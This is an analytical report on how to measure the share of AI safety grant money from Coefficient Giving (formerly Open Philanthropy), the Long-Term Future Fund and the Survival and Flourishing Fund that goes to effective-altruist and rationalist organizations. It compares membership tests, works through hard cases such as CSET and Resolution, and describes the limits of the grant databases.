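# Measuring how much AI safety grant money goes to effective-altruist and rationalist organizations

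## The funders, the communities and the charge

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing catastrophic harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Philanthropists pay for much of the work that happens outside the AI companies. Three of the organizations that direct their money have published their grants for years: Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Critics say that these funders support a small circle of people who know one another. Part of that charge can be measured as the share of the three funders' AI safety money that went to organizations founded or staffed by members of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists.

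The public grant lists do not show what share of the money goes to effective-altruist and rationalist organizations. SFF's list, for instance, has columns for the round, donor, organization, amount, receiving charity and purpose, but none for community ties. Anyone calculating the share has to classify the recipients first, and the result depends on the test for membership.

### The two communities

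Effective altruism is a philosophical and social movement that took shape around Oxford at the end of the 2000s. Its adherents use evidence and explicit reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers, and they try to give everyone's interests equal weight. Some focus on global health, some on farm animals, and some on catastrophes that could cut off humanity's future, including those AI might cause. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can with the physician Bernadette Young in 2009. It asks members to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started the careers adviser 80,000 Hours in 2011, and Ord and MacAskill set up the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in 2012. Members of the movement meet at CEA's EA Global conferences, in local groups and on the Effective Altruism Forum.

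The rationalist community grew up around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Rationalists want to form accurate beliefs and act well on them, drawing on probability theory and the psychology of bias. The community is centred in the San Francisco Bay Area. It has been concerned with AI from the beginning. In 2000, Yudkowsky had founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the danger that AI could wipe out humanity. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, spun off from MIRI in 2012. The nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure owns LessWrong.

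The effective-altruist and rationalist communities overlap heavily. Of 813 self-described effective altruists who answered an early survey of the movement, 255 had heard of it through LessWrong. But neither community contains the other. An effective altruist who works on malaria may have no contact with rationalists, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a prominent rationalist writer who has helped SFF evaluate applications, does not identify as an effective altruist. Rationalists also disagree about where their community ends, which makes its members hard to count.

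### The three funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of its money. Other donors had added more than $300 million by the time it took its current name, but the Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of that went to global health.

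Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking has grown very fast. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that grantmaking puts commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone, the organization committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for funders and grant seekers in the field, gives a 2025 total of about $400 million, based on public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds. One of those funds also supports work on other global catastrophes, which may explain some of the difference from the $351 million figure. The bulletin lists 226 grants for the year, so the mean is about $1.8 million. Grant sizes vary widely,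 and the largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million, for Resolution, a new alignment research organization under Geoffrey Irving.

Professional staff make these decisions, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving takes applications, but according to the bulletin its staff usually find grantees through their own research. It doesn't publish all of its grants on its website, and nobody outside the organization seems to know how much AI safety money the unpublished ones add.

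LTFF is at the other end of the scale. It started in 2017 as a CEA project and takes donations from the public as well as from large donors. EA Funds, the CEA programme that houses it, counts more than 820 grants since then, totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000. The bulletin gives a usual range of $5,000 to $200,000, with many grants going to individuals and brand-new projects. It puts LTFF's giving at about $3 million a year, but that figure is a guess because the fund has not posted a payout report for a long time. LTFF used to spend much more, about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023).

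A small team of fund managers chooses LTFF's grants. By design, most of them spend the bulk of their time on the kind of work the fund supports, such as safety research or running organizations, rather than on grants. The fund publishes a grants database and occasional written reports. *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) notes that some grantees ask to be left out of the reports or to appear anonymously. In 2026 the managers decided to close the fund. Under the plan in Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, roughly three-quarters of the remaining balance of about $3.7 million would go to existing applicants and similar projects, and the rest would go to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, as a seed grant.

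The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is between the other two in size. It calls itself a "virtual fund", meaning that it organizes applications and their evaluation so that donors can decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had received the money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support, also co-founded BERI and CFAR and once worked at MIRI. Tallinn has remained the main donor. Moskovitz joined him for the 2026 main round, so Moskovitz's money now supports two of the three funders.

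The people who evaluate applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), called recommenders, change from round to round. Twelve took part in 2025, three of them anonymously. For each application, every recommender enters a curve that describes how much good each additional dollar would do. Tallinn enters similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender. Software turns the curves into proposed grant amounts, which Tallinn can adjust. To guarantee that recommenders will evaluate an application, the applicant must first get a small "speculation grant" from one of a group of trusted individuals picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser. According to SFF, more than 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

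The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) 2025 round came to $34.33 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), and its 2026 main round came to $63.64 million. Based on the bulletin's count of 89 grants in 2025, the mean grant that year was a little under $400,000. SFF posts each round's grants by recipient on its website. Most of the money goes to reducing risks from AI, but some goes to biosecurity, longevity research and other causes, so a round's total overstates its AI safety giving.

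Coefficient Giving accounts for about nine-tenths of the three funders' combined 2025 total. A pooled share would therefore reflect almost nothing about LTFF or SFF, so it makes more sense to calculate each funder's share separately. The field also includes other funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI safety in 2025 by the bulletin's count, more than SFF and LTFF combined.

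### Grants, recommendations, sponsors and regrants

A grant is money that a funder gives for a stated purpose, normally without expecting it back. A recommendation advises a donor to make a grant. Coefficient Giving's and LTFF's lists mostly record grants, whereas those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) record recommendations. SFF says it "is not a grantmaking entity". The money usually comes from a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity whose donor suggests where the money should go. Money for companies usually comes from a separate firm, Survival and Flourishing Corp. Most recommendations lead to payments, but some fall through for practical reasons, and some are pledges that pay out only if other donors also contribute.

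A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project that has no legal status of its own. SFF will not recommend money for an independent researcher without a fiscal sponsor. The recipient's name can therefore make a project look more or less connected to these communities than it is. In SFF's 2026 list, the money for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, goes to Ashgro, a charity that handles the accounts for many unrelated projects. The money for the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory goes to BERI, so classifying grants only by the receiving charity would count a university laboratory's funding as money for a charity that a CFAR co-founder helped to start.

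Regranting means passing on money received from one funder as grants to others. It links the three records. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022, and LTFF applied to SFF for $1 million to $1.5 million in 2021. Adding all three records together would therefore count some dollars twice. Regranting can also change whether a dollar appears to go to an insider. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives to LTFF, which passes the money to a university laboratory, such as the one David Krueger was starting at Cambridge when LTFF backed it in 2021. The first recipient is clearly an insider, since LTFF belongs to CEA, but the second is a department of an old university. Either recipient could accurately be listed, so anyone counting the money has to choose which one to use.

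### The charge and the funders' answer

The weak form of the charge is that most of the AI safety money from these funders goes to organizations tied to the two communities. Anyone with the grant lists and an agreed test of membership could settle that without knowing anybody's motives. The strong form adds that the money stays in the community because of personal ties, and that an outsider with an equally good proposal would not have won the grant.

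The strong form of the charge could be true even if nobody is corrupt. A grantmaker who has worked with a researcher for years knows how that person thinks and whether they finish things, so a thin proposal from them looks safe when the same proposal from a stranger would look risky. The two sides disagree largely about whether to call this favouritism or a sensible use of information.

Hardly anyone disputes that such ties exist. When LTFF's managers announced the fund's closure, they said that Lightcone Infrastructure would waive its fees to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest. Lightcone's new funding platform will distribute part of the fund's balance and involves some of the same people. A reader replied that the fees mattered less than the fact that, in such a small field, many recipients will be friends and former colleagues of the people who hand out the money. The reader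 considered this inevitable, and acceptable as long as people recognize it.

AI safety funding may soon be much larger. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Only part of that would go to AI safety, but whoever advises those donors will inherit today's habits and contacts.

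The funders' basic answer is that these communities worked on the problem before almost anyone else did. Coefficient Giving says three of its senior staff worked on AI and biological risks for many years, "well before the rest of the world caught up". The LTFF managers recall that few other funders made AI safety grants when they began in 2017. On this account, a funder looking for competent people at that time would have found mostly effective altruists and rationalists, even if the funder had no friends among them.

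Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, accepted the factual part of this in the fund's *May 2021* grant report, writing that effective altruism had influenced a large fraction of the people in AI safety. Gleave was grateful for the community's support, but thought its influence also showed a failure to reach the far larger pool of AI researchers with no connection to it. This was one of the reasons for funding Krueger's laboratory.

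For the early years the timing answer looks strong to me-too critics and defenders alike, because there were so few outsiders to turn down.

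## How to decide which organizations are insiders

Checking the weak form of the charge requires a test for which organizations count as insiders, and at least five tests are plausible. An organization might count if it describes itself as part of the effective-altruist or rationalist community, if a community body launched it, if its founders had already taken part in the community, if a specified fraction of its staff had, or if it depends on community funders. These tests often give different results. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, calls itself a nonpartisan research organization, but its founding director had addressed effective altruists as a fellow member, and nearly all of its early money came from Open Philanthropy.

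### Five tests

Self-description is the easiest criterion to check. A coder, the person classifying the organizations, reads each one's "about" page and launch announcement and looks for a claim to belong. CSET's *Funding Policy* promises data and analysis for policymakers and makes no such claim. The coder doesn't have to guess at anyone's beliefs, so there should be few false positives. But a coder would miss most of the organizations that critics have in mind. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described effective altruism as a movement made famous by Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. A think tank that wants a hearing in Congress has little reason to put that label on its website, whatever its staff believe.

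Some wording is too vague to count as self-description. For example, in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the new alignment organization Resolution promises to give something back to "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". That could mean the rationalists' forums and offices, or whatever AI safety researchers in general use.

An organization passes the launch test if an existing community body set it up. Incorporation papers, sponsorship agreements and early employment records would usually settle this, but few of them are easy to get. People can also agree on most of the facts and still disagree about how to code an organization, as with the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology fellows in Congress and federal agencies. According to Politico, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon in 2022. Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy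 spokesperson, replied that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while consulting for Open Philanthropy, an arrangement that lasted until they had their own legal entity, and that the funder took no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows.

The rule for coding such cases should require more than money. If a start-up grant counts as a launch, every new organization that Open Philanthropy funds automatically becomes an insider. It makes more sense to ask whether the community body also supplied the staff or the legal home. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* doesn't settle whether the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy meets that standard. It reported that Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism, was funding the institute, which doesn't establish who ran it. Even with a good rule, the launch test misses organizations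 that committed effective altruists start on their own, and it includes spin-offs whose staff now come mostly from outside the community.

Classifying an organization by its ties to community bodies also leads to a regress, because those bodies have to be classified too. Resolution drew its founding team from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and from Timaeus, a small nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. Timaeus announced itself on LessWrong in 2023. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, had come through MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and its first funding was a $142,000 grant through the regranting site Manifund. The classification of Resolution therefore depends on that of Timaeus, which depends on those of MATS and Manifund. Researchers can avoid this by writing a short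 list of community bodies before looking at any grants and not adding to it midway. Almost any such list would include the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours, MIRI, CFAR and Lightcone.

The founder test is based on what the founders did before they started the organization. Jason Matheny, who founded CSET in 2019, is an easy case. In a talk to effective altruists, Matheny (2017) described government jobs as low-hanging fruit "that we should be picking as effective altruists". The year before, he had given a talk at the movement's EA Global conference, *Government-driven science and technology*, and he had earlier worked on existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

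Geoffrey Irving, the founder of Resolution, is harder to classify. A coder who read only a CV would count Irving as an outsider. *Why I joined AISI* lists ten years in machine learning, including running teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and then a government job. But well before Resolution existed, Irving commented on the Effective Altruism Forum about careers, decision theory and quantum computing and, according to *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, "got into EA circles" despite a poor impression of the movement's forums.

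The coder has to decide how much participation makes someone an insider, such as whether a run of forum comments is enough, and there is no natural threshold. A low threshold would include people who gave one talk as a favour, while a high one, such as a job at a listed body, would classify Irving as an outsider. The coder also has to decide how many founders must be insiders for the organization to count as one. Resolution names seven founders. Irving and Hoogland have public records of taking part, so Resolution counts if one insider is enough. If more than half must be insiders, the result depends on whether working at Timaeus counts as participation, since four of the seven came from there.

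To apply the staff test, a coder would need a staff list from the right date, background on everyone on it, and a stated threshold such as one half. Almost no organization publishes that much about its staff. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* names eight members of CSET's founding team. Two have documented ties: Matheny, and Helen Toner, who had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy. The others came from places such as the CIA, the federal bench and a Harvard cybersecurity project. A quarter of the team therefore had ties, assuming the official biographies of the other six didn't leave any out. The founding team also soon stopped being representative of the staff, which had grown to more than 50 full-time employees by the spring of 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* entry.

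Staff counts also give a research assistant the same weight as a director, so an organization where one insider makes every decision could count as only 5% insider.

The last test, dependence on community funders, is the best documented. A coder divides the money from those funders by the organization's total income and sets a threshold, perhaps half. CSET publishes its donors' gifts in bands rather than exact amounts, but the bands are enough to apply the test. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) puts Open Philanthropy's giving to CSET between 2019 and 2021 at $97 million. If the list covers every gift since CSET opened, and every other donor gave the maximum for its band, those donors gave about $66 million combined and Open Philanthropy gave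 roughly 60% of the total (a calculation from the published bands). CSET therefore depends on a community funder by any ordinary standard, but that doesn't settle whether it is an insider.

### Why the funding test is circular

The insider share is supposed to show where community funders send their money. If receiving that money makes an organization an insider, these funders will appear to favour insiders no matter whom they fund.

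Let g be the money an organization gets from community funders and o its income from everyone else, and call the organization dependent when g is larger than o. The insider share is then the sum of g across the dependent organizations divided by the sum of g across all of them. If every community grant doubles while o stays the same, some organizations may become dependent and none can stop being so. The insider share therefore rises or stays the same, even though no organization's social ties to the community have changed.

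Suppose a funder gives $1 million each to three organizations whose other income is $0.5 million, $1.5 million and $3 million. Only the first is dependent, so the insider share is one-third. If the funder gives each $2 million instead, the second also becomes dependent and the share rises to two-thirds, even though the same people run the same three organizations.

This affects new organizations most, because they start with no other income. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, launched Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016 with $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), Russell did not plan to announce such a center without substantial new funding. CHAI therefore depended on the grant from the start. Resolution also names Coefficient Giving as its "sole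 funder to start". Even a complete outsider would count as an insider as soon as Open Philanthropy funded their new laboratory.

Counting only income received before the grant under examination would fix the test for an established university group, but a start-up usually has little or no earlier income, and what it has may come from the same circle. For example, *When you donate can matter more than where* quotes Hoogland recalling that Manifund's support was the first research funding Timaeus received.

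An organization's dependence on a funder also changes as it grows. Open Philanthropy's grant to CHAI comes to about $1.1 million a year if spread evenly over five years. Russell thought a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's share would then start at between 56% and 74% and fall to 16%, even if CHAI's people and views stayed the same. This calculation assumes no further grants from Open Philanthropy.

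A researcher should report a think tank's dependence on one funder alongside concentration, separately from the insider share, because dependence concerns a funder's power over its grantees. A funder that supplies most of a think tank's budget could close it, and readers of the think tank's reports may reasonably want to know that. CSET's spokesperson told Politico that the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research.

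### Five hard cases

The five are CSET, CHAI, Resolution, a unit inside the RAND Corporation, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

RAND is an American research organization founded just after the Second World War. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* puts its staff at nearly 2,000 and its annual revenue at more than $350 million. Matheny became its chief executive in 2022. Its Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) worked on AI policy, among other things, and a coder has to choose between classifying the centre and classifying all of RAND. The choice matters a great deal because RAND's founders can't have been effective altruists, as the movement began about sixty years later, and the two 2023 grants that Politico reported, $5.5 million for AI and $10 million for biosecurity, come to less than 5% of a year's revenue.

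TASP looks different from RAND as a whole. SCAI's *Jeff ALSTOTT* (2025), a speaker biography from a conference in Singapore, identifies Jeff Alstott as TASP's founding director and lists jobs in intelligence and at the White House. Politico called Alstott "a well-known effective altruist" without giving its basis. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records a $6 million gift in August 2024. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to use the gift, and Matheny allocated it to TASP. The centre also received a grant in SFF's 2025 round. Without TASP's total budget, nobody can tell whether it depends on this money.

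Matheny's discretion complicates the launch test as well. Open Philanthropy gave the $5.5 million on the same terms, and Matheny used it to start a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Both were legally part of RAND, so by the rule above no community body launched them. A critic could fairly reply that the funder was backing Matheny personally and that RAND was incidental. This objection has some merit, and it is a reason to record who controls a gift as well as which organization receives it.

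There is much less evidence on whether the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, is an insider. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*, a page in an online database of the field, lists the foundation among other SFF grantees. A grant listing shows that an organization received money, but not who founded it, what its staff did earlier or how much other income it has.

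The table below uses four codes. "Yes" and "no" mean public evidence settles the question, "disputed" means the answer depends on how the coder reads the rule or the evidence, and "unknown" means there isn't enough evidence to choose. A "yes" in the launch column requires more than money, and a "yes" in the founder column requires one founder with some public record of taking part. The staff and funder columns both use a threshold of one half.

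| Organization | Describes itself as part of the community | Community body launched it | Founder took part earlier | Half the staff took part earlier | Depends on community funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | No: CSET | No, Georgetown is its home: Open Philanthropy | Yes: Matheny | Unknown, two of eight documented: Open Philanthropy | Yes: Washington Examiner |
| CHAI | No, on a page Berkeley staff reviewed: Open Philanthropy | No, Berkeley is its home: Open Philanthropy | Disputed: Coefficient Giving | Unknown, academic posts only: Open Philanthropy | Yes, at launch: Conn |
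| RAND's TASP | No, on its successor's page: RAND | No, it began as a RAND centre: RAND | Disputed, a newspaper's label: Politico | Unknown, no staff histories: RAND | Unknown, total budget missing: Good Ventures |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, one grant listing: Longterm Wiki |
| Resolution | No: Resolution | Disputed, depends on Timaeus: Resolution | Yes: Irving | Disputed, depends on Timaeus: Resolution | Yes: Resolution |

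CHAI gets a "yes" for funding because Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that the Open Philanthropy grant would be the centre's primary funding. It gets a "disputed" for founders based on Coefficient Giving's *Stuart Russell, Professor of Computer Science and Smith-Zadeh Professor in Engineering* (2014), the record of a conversation between Russell and GiveWell. Russell was then on the advisory board of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Jaan Tallinn had helped to found. This ties him to people in the community, but many eminent scientists lend their names to advisory boards, and Russell's concern about AI could easily have led him there without any interest in effective altruism.

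The five tests give very different results. None of the five organizations passes the self-description test, while three pass the funding test. The founder test best fits the critics' complaint, which is about relationships that existed before the money did. A researcher should use it as the main measure, publish the threshold with it, and report self-description as a very strict alternative.

### When the tie existed, and who denies it

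An organization's affiliations can change, so each code needs a date. Matheny's leadership was an important part of the case for funding CSET in 2019, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. By March 2021 Matheny was working in the White House, and that August Open Philanthropy recommended another $38.9 million for CSET. A coder who goes by founders would still mark the later grant "yes", while one who goes by the leader at the time of the grant would have to assess Matheny's successor.

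The grant date is the fairest date for judging an organization's ties, because only ties that existed by then could have influenced the decision. Today's information includes ties that the grant itself may have produced. After Irving co-founded Resolution, for example, 80,000 Hours had Irving on its podcast. That shows the community's interest in a newly prominent organization, but it isn't evidence of how Resolution got its start. Organizations also change. RAND now has a Center on AI, Security, and Technology that builds on the work of TASP and a second centre, so someone looking up an old TASP grant today would find a different staff and a wider remit. Archived web pages help, where they exist.

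Some people, such as Zvi Mowshowitz, reject the label, and others may have dropped it when it became embarrassing after FTX collapsed in late 2022. Accepting every denial would let people leave the count by changing how they describe themselves, but overruling denials means assigning beliefs to strangers. It is best to code what people did. For example, a reader can check that someone spoke at EA Global in 2016, and this remains true whatever the speaker now thinks of the movement. Politico's description of Alstott doesn't meet that standard, so the table marks that entry "disputed".

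Coding people as outsiders when a search finds no ties will usually understate the insider share, since many ties leave no public trace. Others are public but easy to miss, such as Irving's forum comments, which someone working through hundreds of grants might never look for.

Searching for some organizations more thoroughly than others can distort the count in the other direction. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, a reporter describes reading a Politico article about RAND, running an in-depth Google search and then turning to the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of the evidence on affiliation comes to light this way. That is fine for journalism, but reporters look hardest at organizations already under suspicion, and so find more there. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont* records that RAND received Open Philanthropy money in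 2014 for a research project for Vermont, and probably no one has searched a forum for the people who worked on it. A coder should run the same searches for every organization, for the same length of time, and write "unknown" when they find nothing.

### The cost to the people named

Someone classifying organizations carefully could easily end up with a spreadsheet of several hundred people and their supposed philosophical commitments, including junior researchers who once went to a student meeting.

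A public list of individuals' affiliations would make it much easier to write letters like the one Senator Ted Cruz sent to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz named one RAND researcher as an "effective altruism advocate", and the footnote to that sentence cites two pages about OpenAI's board. He then asked RAND to identify, within two weeks, every employee, fellow, contractor and consultant who had worked on President Biden's executive order on AI.

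European data protection law gives special protection to data about people's philosophical beliefs, though it is unclear whether effective altruism would qualify. A study should publish codes for organizations but name only founders and directors, and it should rely on what those people said or did in public. For staff, a count such as "two of eight" is enough. Leaving out staff names makes the staff codes harder to check, which is another reason to give the staff test little weight. Organizations should also get a chance to correct their codes before publication, since coders will make mistakes.

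### Bounds

Some organizations will remain disputed or unknown however long the coder searches. A single percentage would hide them. Bounds show how much they matter. Let I be the money that went to clear insiders, D the money that went to disputed and unknown organizations, and T the total. Then:

lower bound = I / T

upper bound = (I + D) / T

The gap between the two is D / T, the fraction of the money that the coder couldn't classify.

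Four grants from the hard cases show how this works: $55 million for CSET, $5.6 million for CHAI, the $6 million that went to TASP, and Resolution's $160 million. With the codes in the table, calculation gives these bounds:

| Test | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | 0% | 0% |
| Launch | 0% | 71% |
| Founders | 95% | 100% |
| Staff | 0% | 100% |
| Funders | 97% | 100% |

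These grants are hard cases, so the percentages can't be generalized to AI safety funding as a whole. But the choice of test can matter more than any later step. For the same four grants, self-description gives exactly 0% and the founder test gives at least 95%. Bounds capture only the uncertainty within a test, so a researcher who published results from only one test would hide most of the disagreement.

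Resolution accounts for the whole gap in the launch row. If Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2026 come to $1 billion, whether Resolution is coded as an insider will alone change that year's insider share by 16 percentage points. Because a single large grant can matter this much, it is worth reporting the share by number of grants as well as by money, and spending most of the research time on the biggest recipients.

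### Whether two coders would agree

A test is not much use if two careful people apply it to the same organizations and get different answers. The usual check is to have them work separately and then compare. Simple agreement, the percentage of organizations to which both gave the same code, is too flattering, because two people who guessed at random would agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

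kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Suppose two coders classify 100 invented organizations. They agree that 50 are insiders and 20 are outsiders. Of the other 30, the first coder alone calls 15 insiders, and the second coder alone calls the other 15 insiders. Observed agreement is 70%. Each coder has used "insider" 65 times and "outsider" 35 times. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have said "insider" 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of the time and "outsider" 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25% of the time, so chance alone would give 54.5% agreement. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or about 0.34, which means the coders achieved only about a third of the possible improvement over chance. If the 30 organizations stay disputed, the insider share by number ranges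 from 50% to 80%.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly everything falls into one category, which could well happen here. Suppose two coders agree that 90 organizations are insiders and disagree on another 10, with each coder calling five of those 10 insiders. They agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. This low score is appropriate because the coders never agreed that an organization was an outsider, and outsiders are what a critic would most want to count. A researcher should publish the four underlying counts next to kappa so that readers can tell whether this has happened.

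High agreement between coders doesn't mean their codes are correct. Two coders who relied on the same Politico article would agree about Alstott, and both would be wrong if the article was. Coders should therefore record the source for each code so that a third person can check the evidence.

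## Open Philanthropy's grants database

Open Philanthropy published its grants in one searchable table until it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. The table listed each grant's title, organization, focus area, amount and date. Coefficient Giving now posts a separate list for each fund, so anyone adding up its AI grants has to combine at least two lists.

The entries' descriptions give a coder little help. For example, the description of a $3 million grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation is two sentences long. The first gives the amount, the two-year term and the purpose (general support), and the second describes the group as a nonprofit advocacy organization focused on AI. Neither sentence has any information about the group's founders.

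Older grant pages contain more information. Staff wrote in depth about most grants until September 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*. For some years afterwards, the shorter pages still named the grant's investigator. For example, a copy in Longterm Wiki of the 2021 page for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, names Nick Beckstead. Regular summaries ended in mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, so coders have the least information for the years when the most money went out.

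The database lists the full amount of a two-year grant under a single date, and staff sometimes revise the amount later. According to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, they updated the amount of a July 2024 grant for alignment research, now $680,000, more than a year after making it. Two people who download the list in different months can therefore get different totals for the same year.

The number of entries also differs from the number of grants. Redwood's 2021 entry combines four grants worth $9.42 million. The problem may be much larger in recent data. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) counts more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone in 2025, worth $157 million, while the *AI safety funder bulletin* found 226 public AI grants of every kind, worth about $400 million. If both counts used the same unit, the other $243 million would have been split among at most 26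 grants, averaging more than $9 million each. More likely, the public lists group many small technical grants together or leave some out.

### What the lists leave out

Coefficient Giving says it publishes the "vast majority" of its grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives three reasons for withholding a grant: the grantee's safety, the grantee's wish for privacy, and the risk that opponents could use the information to prepare against work on a contentious political issue. The last reason could easily apply to AI policy groups in Washington, the recipients critics care most about.

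New grants usually appear within a few months, though staff sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first. The delay didn't matter much when annual totals were stable, but a few months of missing grants in 2026 could be worth several hundred million dollars.

Some entries don't name a recipient. In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual grantees and removed names from some older pages. Before that, staff sometimes left the organization column blank for grouped grants. The largest AI entry for 2022, $14.5 million for alignment projects working with deep learning systems, is one of these grouped grants. It makes up 20% of the year's money under the AI label, so the bounds for 2022 start out 20 percentage points apart unless the coder can trace the recipients some other way.

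The database doesn't include rejected applicants. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, wrote in late 2024 that the organization turns down the vast majority of opportunities it comes across, and that most outside guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders can't check them. If 80% of the money went to insiders, it would matter a great deal whether they had submitted 80% of the good proposals or 30%.

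The lists also omit personal ties between staff and grantees. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing these ties with its grants in August 2017 and took down most of the earlier disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. A few stayed up, including those about its 2017 grant to OpenAI. Investigators still have to report such ties internally, and Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says investigators are "often closely tied to the community of other funders and grantees" in their areas.

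### How the focus-area label changes the share

Open Philanthropy filed its AI grants under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", the area that is now the Navigating Transformative AI fund. It used a separate label for grants to build the effective-altruist community and to recruit people to work on catastrophic risks, which was "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" in 2022 and later "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". This work now belongs to a fund that has given more than $400 million in over 250 grants. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement among those the fund supports.

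Filtering the database by the AI label entirely excludes some of the best-known insider organizations. Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours* lists four grants to the careers adviser: $4.25 million and $2.4 million in October 2023, $6.6 million a year later, and $2.7 million for marketing in 2025. All four, which total $15.95 million, are filed under capacity building.

The 2022 entries show how much this can matter. The two labels happened to cover almost the same amount of money that year. The table below uses a deliberately narrow test, counting only money that went to CEA (including its EA Funds programme), 80,000 Hours, MIRI, CFAR or Lightcone. The totals and percentages are calculated from the published entries and rounded separately, and later additions or revisions could change them slightly.

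| 2022 grants | Entries | Total | To the listed community bodies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk label | 47 | $72.3 million | $0.25 million | 0.3% |
| Community growth label | 44 | $72.5 million | $31.6 million | 44% |
| Both labels | 91 | $144.7 million | $31.9 million | 22% |

The same test therefore gives 0.3% or 22%, depending on which entries are in the denominator. Under the AI label, the listed bodies received only $250,000, which went to CEA for an AI safety office at Harvard. Under the other label, CEA also received $8.9 million for a coworking space in Harvard Square. If the coder adds the Effective Ventures Foundation, the charity that then housed both CEA and 80,000 Hours, to the list, the combined share rises to 31%.

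These percentages are far below what the founder test would give, because the short list excludes every organization that community members started on their own. They are useful for isolating the effect of the label. The combined share is an average of the shares under the two labels, weighted by the money in each:

combined share = (insider AI money + insider community money) / (all AI money + all community money)

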